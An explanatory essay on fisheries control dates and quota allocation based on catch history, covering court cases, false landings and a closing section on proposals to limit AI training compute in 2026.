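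Australian fisheries agencies issue "investment warnings", in which they announce that they are reviewing a fishery and that catches, or money spent on boats and licences, after a certain date may not count in any later allocation. Legally this is much closer to a control date than to a moratorium, because people can keep fishing and investing at their own risk. "Investment warning" is arguably a better name than "control date", which means little outside the industry, because a person about to borrow money for a boat will understand the warning immediately.

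Regulators can also restrict how much each boat lands while they work on a programme. When the Pacific council began considering individual quotas for trawlers in 2003, those boats already had two-month landing limits. A trawler catching its full limit could not build history any faster, whatever its owner believed about the control date. Boats below their limits still could, and an owner with a second, idle boat could send it out to fish under a second set of limits. The dredging limits on surf clam boats had created the same incentive, so such limits work best when few permits are unused.

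## Holding to the control date until quota is issued

A council may take seven years or more to issue quota after it announces a control date. By then, some owners have retired, sold their boats or moved to other fisheries, and new owners have replaced them. If 8% of owners leave each year, 78% of the original owners remain after three years but only 56% after seven. An allocation based on the old date gives quota to many people who have left the fishery, and their replacements have to buy or lease it.

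When the time comes to allocate quota, the council is tempted to move the control date later. Any speculative fishing has already happened, so counting the later years can't cause more of it in this fishery, and doing so would match quota to the people now fishing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Owners can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the date from the start.

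Moving the date also shifts quota from people who heeded the warning to people who ignored it. In the earlier fishery with three owners, suppose the control date falls at the end of year 4 and B surges in year 5. If the council keeps the date, A and C each get 40% of the quota and B gets 20%. If it counts year 5, B gains almost 16 percentage points from A and C.

### Control dates as a repeated game

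Councils have a reason besides fairness to keep an inconvenient control date. They manage many fisheries, and owners in the next one can look at what happened in the last. In game theory this is a repeated game, in which breaking a promise now affects how people respond later.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries off West Coast States* (2010), the rule that created individual quotas for the Pacific groundfish trawl fleet, relies on this argument. If a council keeps announcing and abandoning control dates, the service wrote, each announcement "will become a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". Owners would take it to mean that quotas are coming and they still have time to build catch history.

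Going by the earlier numbers, a council probably wouldn't have to drop many control dates to make speculation profitable. Fishing for history was profitable when its chance of counting was above 12%, so if quotas are 80% likely, the chance of the council dropping the date has to stay below about 15%. Suppose owners judge that chance from the council's record. If the council has kept five dates and then drops one, they would put the chance at one in six, or 17%, which is enough to make speculation profitable next time.

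How much a council should give up to protect its reputation depends on how often it will need a control date. The rush in the fishery with 50 boats cost owners $3.75 million. Suppose a broken promise caused a rush of that size every time the council announced a later date. At a discount rate of 8%, the present value of those losses would be about $22 million if it announced a date every two years, and about $3 million if it announced one every ten years. A council that seldom uses control dates could reasonably decide that fixing a bad allocation is worth the damage to its reputation.

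This calculation assumes that owners never trust the council again, which is probably too harsh. They might forgive a change made for a good reason, or ignore what happened in another fishery. Council members also may not care much about rushes that happen after they leave.

### The halibut cut-off in court

Fishermen who lost out under the Alaskan halibut and sablefish programme challenged its old cut-off date in court. The government issued the final rule in November 1993 but ignored all landings after 1990 when it allocated quota. Someone who last fished in 1988 could receive quota, while someone who fished only from 1991 to 1993 received none.

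One of the plaintiffs fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but fished for salmon instead in 1988, 1989 and 1990, the three years that decided who qualified. With a dozen seasons of halibut fishing before the cut-off, this plaintiff could hardly have been speculating.

When the government limited access to a fishery, federal law required it to "take into account" factors including present participation, past fishing practices and dependence on the fishery, the fishery's economics, and whether the boats could fish for something else. The plaintiffs argued that fishing three years before the rule was not "present" participation.

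In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the appeal court upheld the cut-off. Judge Kleinfeld reasoned that Congress had not defined "present participation" and had made it only one of several factors. He added that 1988 to 1990 was roughly the present when the council began work on the plan in 1990. Studies and public comment take time, he wrote, so the government could not be expected to count fishing right up to the day of the final rule.

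The court also thought the government had a good reason to ignore the years in between. Counting them would have encouraged people to buy boats and fish harder for quota, and the programme was meant to reduce both. The council had already argued in a 1992 environmental study that extending the period would reward people who had fished more in 1991 in the hope of an extension, and could make the council less credible.

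The delay still troubled the court, partly because the government had caused some of it by missing legal deadlines. The law gave the Secretary of Commerce 110 days to issue final regulations after receiving the plan, and he took 379. The court concluded that the delay had "pushed the limits of reasonableness" but did not make the rule unlawful. If the Secretary had met the deadline, the regulations would have come out in February 1993, more than two years after the last landings that counted, so his lateness accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between those landings and the regulations.

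Kleinfeld called the case troubling and wrote that "perfectly innocent people" had suffered great economic losses. Those left out included crew members who owned no boat, and boat owners who had fished for halibut or sablefish only before 1988 or after 1990. He also pointed out that any cut-off keeps getting older, so fishermen in 2005 would still be living with an allocation based on catches before 1991.

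The plaintiffs then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In the government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in March 1997, Dellinger, Schiffer and colleagues noted that the plaintiffs accepted the need for some cut-off date. The two sides disagreed only about how old it could be. The appeal court's ruling stood, and the same court relied on it twenty years later in a dispute over a much longer delay.

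### Pacific whiting

Pacific whiting is an abundant fish that spoils quickly, so boats deliver it to processing plants on shore or to motherships, which process it at sea. Before quotas, only boats with a limited-entry permit could fish for it, but they raced each other until the fleet reached its catch limit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Control date for a possible quota programme |
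| 9 January 2004 | Official notice of the control date |
| 24 May 2005 | Second notice makes clear that the date may apply to processors |
| November 2008 | Pacific council votes for the programme |
| 1 October 2010 | Government publishes the final rule |
| 1 January 2011 | Programme takes effect |
| December 2011 | District court rejects the explanation for the qualifying years |
| 28 March 2013 | Government decides to keep the same years |
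| 3 August 2016 | Appeal court upholds that decision |

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries Off West Coast States and in the Western Pacific* (2004) announced the control date to discourage extra fishing "based on economic speculation". Like other such notices, it said only that later catches might not count towards quota. When the programme began seven years later, boats received quota based on their permits' catches from 1994 to 2003. The government gave 20% of the shore-based whiting quota to processors, based on the fish they had handled from 1998 to 2004.

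A group of fishing companies sued over which years of catch history counted. In December 2011 a district court ruled that the service had not reasonably explained why it used 2003 for some purposes and 2004 for others. The court reasoned that if the control date was important enough to exclude seven years of fishing, the service had to explain why processors got an extra year. It left the quotas in place and gave the service until 1 April 2013 to reconsider.

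The Pacific council compared the existing years with three alternatives, which for boats were 1994 to 2007, 1994 to 2010 and 2000 to 2010. After three meetings and more than seven hours of public testimony, it recommended no change. The National Marine Fisheries Service accepted the recommendation in *Fisheries off West Coast States* (2013), four days before the court's deadline.

The service gave several reasons besides credibility for holding to the control date. Counting catch from later years would have concentrated quota in fewer hands and moved some of it north, away from older fishing ports. It would also have let some owners gain twice. Seven permits had shifted from other groundfish to whiting after 2003, so their owners would have kept quota for the fish they used to catch and gained more for whiting.

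It also explained the extra year for processors. The 2004 notice listed boat owners, permit owners, operators and crew as possible quota recipients, but not processors, and the service did not correct this until 2005. Before the control date, some processors had also invested in plants that only began handling whiting in 2003 or 2004. This exception probably did little harm to the credibility of control dates, because it helped people who had not received a clear warning.

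The council's own history complicates the credibility argument, because the council had dropped its 1998 control date for groundfish and counted catches up to 2003. Owners who heeded the 1998 warning had lost out to those who ignored it. The council may have been right to keep to its control date the second time, but anyone who had followed the fishery since the 1990s had good reason to think it might not.

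### The case for counting later years

Pacific Dawn, a fishing company, and Jessie's Ilwaco Fish Company, a processor in Washington State, challenged the 2013 decision. Both had received some quota for their earlier history, but much less than they needed for the whiting they now handled. *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Walsh and Fanger, 2014) sets out their case.

There was an innocent explanation for the growth in fishing after 2003. The government declared whiting overfished in 2002 and recovered in 2004. Catches doubled by 2005 and 2006 because there were more fish to catch. Processors found new foreign markets and spent heavily on their plants. Any fishing business would have responded to these changes, whether or not it expected quotas.

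The length of the delay supports this. An owner might accept a season or two of losses to build catch history, but seven years of losses would be an expensive bet on a council changing its mind. Boats that fished for whiting every year from 2004 through 2010 were probably making money from it. A speculator could have stayed that long too, but speculation is a less likely explanation for most of the catch.

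Walsh and Fanger argued that the "true speculators" were owners who had stopped fishing, kept their permits and waited for free quota. Active companies now had to pay them for the right to catch fish. Fourteen of 43 permits depended on whiting for more than half of their revenue from 2007 to 2010. Walsh and Fanger complained in the brief that the service had never explained why harm to those 14 was unimportant.

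The amounts at stake were larger than the service's word "modest" suggests. Using 2000 to 2010 would have moved 17% of the shore-based quota held by boats, 18% of the mothership quota and 3% of the processors' quota to different owners. The brief valued the shore-based part at $3.7 million, which seems to be the price of one year's fish, but quota is a claim on many years of fish. The service mentioned a Canadian trawl fishery where quota sold for four to nine times the yearly value of the catch. At that rate, the shore-based shift alone would have been worth $15 million to $33 million.

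The companies also had the stronger argument about what counts as dependence on a fishery. The service treated owning a permit as a sign of dependence, because a permit can only be used for fishing. But the North Pacific council had distinguished between investing in "a fishery privilege" and investing in a fishing operation. An owner with an idle permit can lose the price of the permit, while an active company may also have a boat, a crew and a loan to pay for.

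But everyone had been warned. Owners who wanted more catch history could buy another permit, and 18 permits were transferred with their catch history after the control date. Some fishermen told the service that they had retired boats because they expected the date to hold. Counting later years would have penalised them for reducing an oversized fleet, which the council had hoped owners would do. Several owners who would have gained from counting later years still asked the service to keep the old ones.

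### The 34 inactive permits

The two sides argued most sharply about quota for permits that had landed no whiting since 2003. The companies counted 34 of them, almost a fifth of the permit holders who received quota. The service replied that most owners of these permits were still active in some way, and that only about 1.5% of the quota had gone to "truly latent" permits.

These figures measure different things. Some of the 34 permits were idle in the shore-based fishery but active with motherships, or the reverse. The service then removed permits whose owners fished for whiting with another permit.

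| Test applied to the years after 2003 | Permits | Shore-based quota | Mothership quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whiting landed in the sector concerned | 34 | About 10% | About 10% |
| No whiting landed in either sector | 15 | About 5% | About 1.5% |
| Owner also fished no other whiting permit | 9 | About 1.7% | About 1.5% |

The appeal court later wrote that only 1.5% of the permits were truly inactive, but the National Marine Fisheries Service had given that figure as their share of the quota. Nine inactive permits would be about a quarter of the 34, so the court's mistake makes them seem rarer than they were, though the service was right that little quota went to them.

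The service's test is generous to owners with several permits. Someone who fished with one permit and left another idle received quota for both, and the test counts neither as latent. A company that has to lease quota is no better off because the idle permit's owner has another boat at sea. But an owner who parks one of two boats has helped to shrink the fleet, and taking away the idle permit's quota would punish the owner for doing so.

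A requirement to have landed some whiting after 2003 would have removed many idle permits from the allocation. Commenters suggested a minimum of 500 tonnes between 2003 and 2010. But owners who expected such a rule would have had a strong reason to send idle boats out to meet it. A very low minimum would have caused less fishing, but it would have been so easy to meet that it excluded few of the owners it was aimed at.

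### What the courts decided

The appeal court ruled for the government in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, in an opinion by Ikuta (2016). But the court doubted that fishing in 2003 or 2004 could count as present participation in 2010, and the government had not claimed that it did. The government's position was weaker than in the halibut case, where the court could still call the qualifying years roughly present.

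The government won anyway because the law required it only to consider present participation, which it had done. The government could then give more weight to protecting control dates and not rewarding extra fishing after 2003. The court also accepted the reasons for giving processors an extra year.

Both courts asked whether the government had considered the right factors and rationally connected the facts to its decision, a test Ikuta described as "highly deferential". A court can uphold a cut-off under this test while believing that a different one would have been fairer, and Kleinfeld came close to saying that about the halibut cut-off. Neither court measured how much speculation had taken place, or whether the cut-off had prevented any.

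The National Marine Fisheries Service said it could not separate speculative fishing from ordinary fishing after 2003, or tell whether speculation would have been worse without a control date. It reported that more boats fished for whiting after 2004 and that the shore-based season got shorter, even though catch limits rose. Boat owners may have been trying to build catch history, but a recovering stock and better markets would also attract boats.

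Environmental Defense Fund's *Our impact* reports that whiting fishermen landed 40% more fish in 2011 than in 2010 and earned more than twice their usual profit. The group, which joined the case on the government's side, argued that overturning the control dates would have destabilised the fishery just as quotas were starting to work. But the higher catch and profit presumably came from ending the race for fish and from a good year, and owners could have had both with different qualifying years.

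The two rulings therefore show that an American council can lawfully keep a control date for about seven years if it explains why, but not that it should. They also don't establish how much longer a council could wait, because the whiting companies did not argue that the government had taken too long to develop the programme.

### Reducing the harm from a long delay

A faster process would help most, because the control date would then exclude fewer people. Deadlines can help only if they cover the slow stages and someone enforces them. In the halibut case, the government missed the legal deadline for its final rule and faced no consequences. In the whiting case, the service met the district court's deadline, but most of the original delay came while the council was designing the programme. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Trawl rationalization* dates the main vote to November 2008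 and the final submission to May 2010. The service published the rule less than five months later.

A council could promise that a control date will expire if it hasn't voted for a programme within, for example, five years. This would protect people from an endless threat of exclusion, but it would also give owners a reason to catch extra fish in the hope that the council is late. If there is an 80% chance that quotas will eventually be issued and a 20% chance that the council will miss its deadline, an extra tonne of catch has a 16% chance of counting, which is again above the threshold. The council could avoid this by saying that catches from those five years will never count, but then expiry would do little for people who fished during that time.

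Hardship provisions can help people who missed the qualifying years for reasons unrelated to speculation. For example, accepting older landings as proof of participation would have let the halibut plaintiff with a dozen earlier seasons qualify, without rewarding any fishing after the council began its work. But the same provision would admit people who had left the fishery for good, unless applicants also had to show that they had returned or had planned to.

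Another kind of hardship provision gives people time to adjust. When the Pacific council first limited groundfish permits in 1994, it gave temporary permits to boats that had fished a little before August 1988 but not enough to qualify for a permanent one. Their owners could keep fishing until the end of 1996 while they bought a permanent permit or left. They could not sell the temporary permits, and in 2010 the National Marine Fisheries Service refused to count catches made under them. The temporary permits let owners recover some of their investment without giving them a lasting claim on the fishery.

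Newcomers who complain are usually told to buy quota. This lets an efficient company grow whatever its history, but the company has to pay for what its competitors received free. One commenter assumed that whiting quota would lease for 30% of the value of the fish, which the service considered plausible but possibly high. At that rate, a company that lands $1 million of whiting and owns quota for half of it would pay $150,000 a year to catch the rest. Whiting companies could only lease at first, because the programme barred permanent sales of quota for two years and the reconsideration extended the ban until 2014.

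Newcomers may also find it hard to compete for leases. Some commenters cited an article on Canadian halibut in which Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards argued that owners with free quota are financially stronger and can bid up the price. Bruce Turris replied that quota still moves to efficient operators and that the complaint is really about who gets the income. Turris may be right about efficiency, but that doesn't help a newcomer who can't get a loan.

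Attaching catch history to the permit reduces this disadvantage for newcomers. Someone who bought a whiting permit in 2006 received quota for its catches up to 2003, even if the seller had caught all the fish. The price of the permit presumably reflected this, but the buyer at least knew what history came with it. The National Marine Fisheries Service described attaching history to permits as its way of recognising recent participation. The halibut programme credited people instead, so the buyer of a boat received no quota for the seller's catches.

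Regulators can also use recent information that owners have little reason to distort. The groundfish programme needed to give each permit some quota for overfished species that boats catch by accident. Area closures had changed where and how boats fished, so the service used logbooks from 2003 to 2006 to see the new patterns. But it still based each permit's quota for the main species on catches from 1994 to 2003, so an owner gained nothing by simply fishing more in 2005.

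Finally, a council can reserve some quota for newcomers, but dividing the reserve based on recent catch could bring back the rush. Suppose newcomers land 10% of the fish after the control date, and the council promises them 10% of the quota in proportion to those landings. Each tonne a newcomer lands then earns as much quota as it would have without the control date, because newcomers are sharing a tenth of the quota across a tenth of the catch.

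Equal shares or a lottery would avoid this problem, as long as people can't get extra shares or entries by registering several businesses. The groundfish programme had a pool that worked somewhat like this. The government had bought out some permits in 2003 to shrink the fleet, and the council divided the catch history of those permits equally among the ones that remained, so no owner could get a bigger part of the pool by fishing harder after the control date. The National Marine Fisheries Service said the equal division would help smaller producers get enough quota, while larger ones could better afford to buy more.

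## Checking the catch records

A council that never moves its control date can still give quota to the wrong people if the catch records are false. The date does not stop an owner from claiming false landings from earlier years.

Fishing just to build catch history and claiming false catches need different remedies. If an owner sends out an idle boat and lands 50 tonnes just to build history, the buyer pays for real fish and an auditor will find nothing wrong. The council can deny credit for those fish only by choosing which years count. If the owner lands nothing and writes down 50 tonnes, or claims 50 tonnes that another boat caught, someone has to check the records, because choosing early years won't exclude a false entry for an early year.

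False landings are also cheaper than real ones. In the earlier example, an extra tonne of history is worth $2,450 if it counts, and the owner loses $300 catching it. A false tonne costs nothing to catch, so the main cost is the risk of a penalty. Hatcher, Pascoe and colleagues (2002), in *Future options for UK fish quota management*, an economic evaluation for the British government, explain that the expected penalty for breaking a quota has to be at least as large as the expected profit. By the same logic, if a false tonne with a 50% chance of counting is worth $1,225 and inspectors detect one false tonne in 20, the penalty would have to be at least $24,500 a tonne.

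Few regulators could charge that much, but they could cancel a cheat's entire catch history. This should deter established owners, though it would hardly worry someone with no genuine history to lose.

### What each record can prove

No single document proves that a particular boat caught a particular fish in a particular place, so auditors compare several.

| Record | Who makes it | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
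|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook | Captain | Where and when the boat caught the fish | The captain can invent an entry |
| Sales note | Buyer | Weight sold and price paid | The buyer may be helping the seller |
| Tax return | Owner | Total income from fishing | It seldom separates species or areas |
| Dockside weighing | Independent weigher | How much fish came ashore | Nobody can repeat it years later |
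| Satellite tracking | Equipment on the boat | Where the boat was | A boat can be present without fishing |

Reporting rules often leave gaps in the catch records of small boats. Hatcher and Read explain in *The Allocation of Fishing Rights in UK Fisheries* that European rules required logbooks only for vessels of at least 10 metres. A smaller boat's catch history therefore depends mostly on its buyers' records.

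A sales note signed by a buyer is harder to fake than a logbook entry because the buyer's accounts also have to match. If a processor signs for 50 tonnes that never arrived, its books will show a payment it never made and fish it never resold. The processor takes on the risk of being caught, while the boat owner gets the quota.

Tax makes inflating a catch record more expensive, unless the buyer helps offset it. Suppose fish sells for $2,000 a tonne and the owner pays 25% tax on declared income. Each false tonne then costs $500 in tax, so declaring it is worthwhile only if the chance that the year will count towards quota is above about 20%. But the buyer can deduct the same $2,000 as a business expense. If the buyer pays tax at the same rate and passes the saving back to the owner, they pay no extra tax between them.

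Buyer and seller may both gain from a false record if one company owns the boat and the processing plant, or if the council gives quota to processors. In the Pacific whiting programme, for example, an invented delivery in a year that counted towards both allocations could have earned quota for the boat and the plant. Nothing in the whiting litigation suggests that anyone did this, but a council that plans to give quota to processors should not treat their signatures as independent evidence.

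### Ghost fishing in Britain

Until the late 1990s the British government recalculated most quota shares every year from each boat's landings over the previous three years, known as its track record. It gave most of the quota to producer organisations, associations of vessel owners that manage quota for their members. An owner who caught less than the full allocation one year would receive less in later years.

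The loss was surprisingly persistent. Suppose an owner leaves 100 tonnes uncaught in one year and catches the full allocation every year afterwards. The next allocation is 33 tonnes lower than it would have been, the one after that is 44 tonnes lower, and the loss eventually settles at 50 tonnes a year. Likewise, Hatcher and colleagues write that a group that leased 100 tonnes for one year and never returned any would eventually gain 50 tonnes a year.

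An owner could avoid this loss by recording 100 tonnes that nobody had caught. People in the industry called this "ghost fishing" or "paper fish". A government review group reported in July 1996 that owners were making catches "unnecessarily" or misrecording them to protect their track records, according to *United Kingdom Association of Fish Producer Organisations v Secretary of State* (Cranston, 2013), a High Court judgment on a later quota dispute.

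The government had some protection against inflated claims. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, landings above a producer organisation's allocation did not count towards its track record, so ghost fishing would have been most useful for filling quota that members had failed to catch. But producer organisations could also choose which quotas to manage, so they could build up a record under the government's monthly landing limits and then ask for their own allocation. In 1995 the government made them accept allocations for all bottom-dwelling species, a change that Hatcher and colleagues say was partly meant to reduce ghost fishing.

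Nobody seems to have estimated how many tonnes of ghost fish owners declared. Hatcher and Read write that fishermen increasingly abused the system, for example by recording catches in areas where they had not fished, but they give no count. Hatcher and colleagues found that the data needed to evaluate British quota management rigorously did not exist, so they relied mainly on economic theory. The government, the industry and outside economists all seem to have believed that ghost fishing was happening, which is decent evidence that it was, but doesn't show how much of it there was.

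### Fixing the shares in 1999

On 1 January 1999, the government replaced the rolling system with a fixed quota allocation for each licensed boat over 10 metres, based on landings from 1994 to 1996. It had announced the change in June 1998, too late for anyone to catch more fish in those years. The 1998 allocations had used the same three years as the 1997 allocations, so nobody could gain by landing more in the run-up to the change.

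Owners could now leave quota uncaught without losing any of it later. Cranston notes that some boats could take other work, such as guarding pipelines and cables, without harming their track records. In September 2000 the fisheries minister, Elliot Morley, said there was less incentive to fish simply to maintain quota shares. One would expect this, but Morley was describing his own government's policy and gave no measurement.

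Opinion in the industry is hard to judge. In the 1998 consultation, 197 of the 215 individual vessel owners who replied opposed fixed allocations. In a later telephone survey by Hatcher and colleagues, about 70% of owners of larger boats in producer organisations said they had supported fixed allocations. Opponents may have been more likely to answer the consultation, and some owners may have changed their minds once they held a valuable asset. Morley thought the quota trade was probably worth more than £1 billion to the industry.

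Fixing the shares removed the reason to invent new landings, but any false landings from 1994 to 1996 still counted. The review group complained about ghost fishing in mid-1996, so some of the records behind the permanent shares were presumably wrong. Even a government that bases shares on past years needs to check the records if owners had a reason to lie at the time.

The incentive to fish for unused quota, or to falsely declare it as caught, can also return if owners expect the government to take away what they don't use. In 2012 the government announced that it would move some quota from English producer organisations to boats under 10 metres, to make fuller use of the national quota. The producer organisations went to court and lost.

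After Britain left the European Union, the government again used track records, this time to divide additional quota among England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2021 and 2022. Defra's *Fisheries* (2023), a consultation response from the environment and fisheries department, explains that the division relied mostly on landings from 2012 to 2019, a long period chosen to even out anomalies. A long average reduces the effect of one false year but does little about a boat that misreports every year. Four respondents suggested a rolling period, which could bring back speculative fishing if governments encouraged their fleets to keep landings high.

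### When owners start hiding fish

Once quota limits what a boat can land, its owner has a reason to under-report the catch, because unreported fish can be sold without using up quota. British fishermen called these unreported landings "black fish". Morley told Parliament that it was not possible to estimate the amount meaningfully (Hansard, 1998).

Under Britain's rolling system, an owner might want to exaggerate one catch and hide another. The owner could take fish from an area where the boat has no quota left and record them in an area where it has quota to spare. This would hide the illegal catch and build catch history. The total weight on the sales note would be correct, so an inspector would need the boat's position to discover the false record.

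A buyer's signature also protects less against hidden fish than against invented fish. To invent fish, the seller has to persuade the buyer to record a delivery that never happened, but hidden fish are a real catch, and both can profit if the buyer gets it at a discount.

Peru's anchovy industry shows how much catch can go unrecorded when the buyer controls the scales. The Center for Public Integrity analysed more than 100,000 factory weighing records from 2009 to the first half of 2011, after Peru had introduced individual quotas. It found that at least 630,000 tonnes of fish, worth nearly $200 million as fishmeal, had gone missing. Most companies systematically under-reported the weight of about half their landings, in some cases by 50%. The head of the main industry group said the boats' declared catches differed from the factory weights because captains made inaccurate estimates.

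Some of the fish went missing for reasons other than quotas, since under-weighing also saved companies tax and let them pay less to crews, who earned a percentage of the catch. The crews had a reason to want accurate weights, so letting them or their union watch the scales might help. It would help less against landings above the boat's quota, because the crew could share in the profit from those.

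### The disputed 40,000 tonnes

Russia and Peru each reported about 40,000 tonnes of South Pacific jack mackerel for 2010, and the two figures seemed to cover mostly the same fish. The dispute centred on the *Lafayette*, a Russian-flagged floating fish factory converted from an oil tanker. SPRFMO's *Information Paper for the Review Panel* (2013) describes the events in detail.

In November 2009 Russia told the organisation's secretariat that the *Lafayette* would fish for jack mackerel that season. The secretariat had seen a news report describing it as a processing ship and asked Russia for confirmation. Russia replied that the ship would fish as a trawler. But when French officials inspected the ship in Tahiti in January 2010, they found no fishing gear. The winch had no cable, and the factory equipment was new and unused.

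Russia later sent satellite positions for December 2009, which showed the *Lafayette* near Micronesia in the last four days of the year, thousands of kilometres from the jack mackerel grounds off South America. SPRFMO's secretariat still put the ship back on the list of those that had actively fished in 2009, because it had been somewhere in the organisation's huge area. Ships that fished in 2009 could raise a country's fleet limit, and the *Lafayette* made up about two-thirds of the 74,470 gross tons of Russian ships that SPRFMO recorded for that year.

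The catch reports for 2010 were even harder to reconcile:

| Reported for 2010 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Russia's catch, all credited to the *Lafayette* | 41,315 |
| Peru's catch | 40,516 |
| Fish that four Peruvian ships transferred to the *Lafayette* | 31,275 |

The transfers account for about three-quarters of Russia's claim. Peru's figures covered only four of the six ships involved, so the other two may account for much of the rest. Chile (2013) argued in a memorandum that counting both claims would credit the same fish twice.

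The head of the company that owned the *Lafayette* told the Center for Public Integrity that the ship could not fish alone but could hold one end of a net while another ship hauled in the catch. No other Russian ship was in the area in 2010, so the second ship would have had to be foreign. Spanish inspectors concluded in 2011 that even fishing with a second ship was highly unlikely. The *Lafayette* was 228 metres long, about four times the length of a typical ship used for this kind of fishing, and had no equipment for finding fish or hauling in a net. Russia replied that the ship had valid certificates as a fishing vessel, and that it could not fully investigate a private company without an inspection report signed by both sides.

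Most of these fish clearly existed, unlike the British ghost fish. Chinese Taipei thought the dispute was about whether a processing ship's cargo should count as catch for the ship's flag country, which depended on how the treaty defined "fishing" and "fishing vessel". A regulator can avoid some of this argument by deciding, before the qualifying years begin, who gets credit when one ship catches fish and another processes them.

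Russia's claim was nearly 6% of the total 2010 catch, which scientists had put at about 712,000 tonnes. A 6% share of the 2013 limit would have given Russia roughly 20,000 tonnes. The double claim also affected the science, because researchers included both countries' figures in their 2011 stock assessment and did not remove Russia's until the following year.

Detailed records would have settled the matter much sooner. In 2011 SPRFMO told its secretariat to check each country's annual catch against records of every haul of the net, but Russia said it would not apply that rule to its 2010 catch. The secretariat left the Russian figure out of its catch tables in March 2012, more than two years after the French inspection. The problem may not have been isolated, because a list of SPRFMO meeting papers from October 2012 includes an investigation into double counting between Ukraine and New Zealand.

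### The New Zealand scampi inquiries

A catch record can be accurate and still be unfair if officials helped one company build it. Two public inquiries examined claims of this kind about New Zealand's fishery for scampi, a small deep-water lobster. The news site Scoop reported the allegations that fisheries officials had favoured Simunovich Fisheries and helped it build a dominant catch record between 1990 and 1992. Those years mattered because the government used catch history to divide the catch limits in the main scampi areas.

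Parliament's Primary Production Committee reported on its scampi inquiry in December 2003. In the government's response that month, published by Scoop as *Scampi inquiry delivers thorough report*, the responsible minister said the committee had completely dismissed the central allegations of corruption. But the committee had also found that six fishers had a justified grievance about their treatment, and it recommended payments to them. The minister still intended to introduce scampi quota in 2004 based on catch history.

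The State Services Commission, which oversaw the public service, held the other inquiry. According to Scoop's *SSC Scampi Inquiry*, many witnesses did not repeat their earlier allegations. *Select Committee Scampi Decision Fishy*, a press release on Scoop, quotes an inquiry finding that the ministry's handling of its vessel policy had given Simunovich "preferential and favourable treatment" over other fishers. The release comes from a critic campaigning on the issue, so it may quote selectively. Still, the finding is compatible with the committee's, because officials can treat companies unequally through poor administration rather than corruption.

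Checking landings would not have revealed this problem, because it concerned who had been allowed to fish. Officials who decide which boats may enter a fishery during the qualifying years are also deciding who will get quota. An audit should therefore cover permit decisions as well as catches, and a different agency should probably carry it out.

### Appeals

Applicants usually have to prove any landings missing from the official records. In the Alaskan halibut and sablefish programme, the government began with its own data, and applicants who disagreed had to supply evidence. It accepted only state or federal catch reports as proof of a landing. For deliveries to shore, these were mainly "fish tickets", which the buyer had to complete. An owner could not prove a landing with a logbook or a crew member's testimony alone. Someone claiming credit as a leaseholder could support the claim with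 a written lease or a notarised statement from both parties.

These rules make it hard to claim invented landings, but they also disadvantage honest people whose buyers failed to file the paperwork. The rules are probably still better than accepting personal records, because an owner can write a convincing logbook years later. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by sending owners their official totals every year, so they can catch errors while buyers are still in business and people remember the landings.

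Only about 2% of applicants in the Alaskan programme appealed, filing 179 appeals in total. The low rate suggests that most applicants could accept the official figures, but it is little evidence of how many records were too high, because nobody appeals over getting too much quota.

Other owners have little reason to challenge an inflated claim in a large fishery. In the earlier example, with 100 million pounds of history and a TAC of 20 million pounds, someone who invents 50,000 pounds of history gains almost 10,000 pounds of quota a year. An honest owner with 50,000 pounds of history loses about five pounds a year, which is not worth the trouble of an appeal.

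The jack mackerel dispute was different because only a few countries shared the fishery, and each could lose a noticeable amount. Chile, China, the European Union and South Korea all wrote to the secretariat about the *Lafayette* or doubtful catch figures. When SPRFMO gave Russia no share of the 2013 catch, Russia objected, and the case went to a three-member SPRFMO review panel. Its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) came out on 5 July, four days after a hearing in The Hague.

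Russia argued that SPRFMO's commission had no power to verify catches reported before the commission existed. Chile replied that the commission had a duty to check any data it used to divide the catch, and that Russia had offered no evidence to counter the ship inspections. Chile's position seems right in principle, because almost every allocation based on catch history relies on records from before the programme began.

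Russia nevertheless won at least part of its case. Carvajal (2013), in *Separate Opinion of Sra. Valeria Carvajal*, explains that the panel recommended an alternative to the commission's decision, which the rules allowed only if the panel found that the decision had unjustifiably discriminated against Russia. Carvajal, whom the commission's chair had appointed to the panel, accepted this reluctantly. Rejecting the *Lafayette*'s catch still left grounds for giving Russia something, because five other Russian ships had fished for jack mackerel in 2009 and Russia had supplied detailed records for them.

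A fishery with thousands of small owners can't rely on rivals to find false claims, so the regulator has to look for them itself, perhaps by checking a random sample of records and the records of any boat whose landings rose sharply in a year that counts toward quota.

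## What a compute allowance based on past training would reward

No government allocates computing power to AI developers in proportion to their past use. But several people proposed limits on AI computing in 2026, and any limit that differs between companies needs a rule for setting each company's share. Past use would be an obvious candidate, for much the same reason as in fisheries. The biggest users could block the scheme, and they would lose least if shares were based on past use.

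Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers run these operations on specialised chips, and the largest models need close to 10^27 of them. A compute allowance would be a right to use a stated amount of training compute in a given period.

### Proposals to limit AI compute

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Some of the proposals that followed would restrict how each company uses its computers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each company should use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean,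 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a company uses to improve its models, for example at 15%. The cap would cover experiments and data generation as well as training.

These proposals let every company use the same percentage of its compute for improving models, so a company's allowance depends on its current size rather than its history. At a cap of 15%, a company that wants one more unit of compute for improving models has to run 6.7 more units in total and find another use for 5.7 of them. Companies would therefore have some reason to buy extra chips, but mainly if they had customers to serve with them.

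Other proposals limit what models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for companies in democratic countries to have common limits on the rate of AI progress. His outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes capability thresholds, which would block the training or release of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

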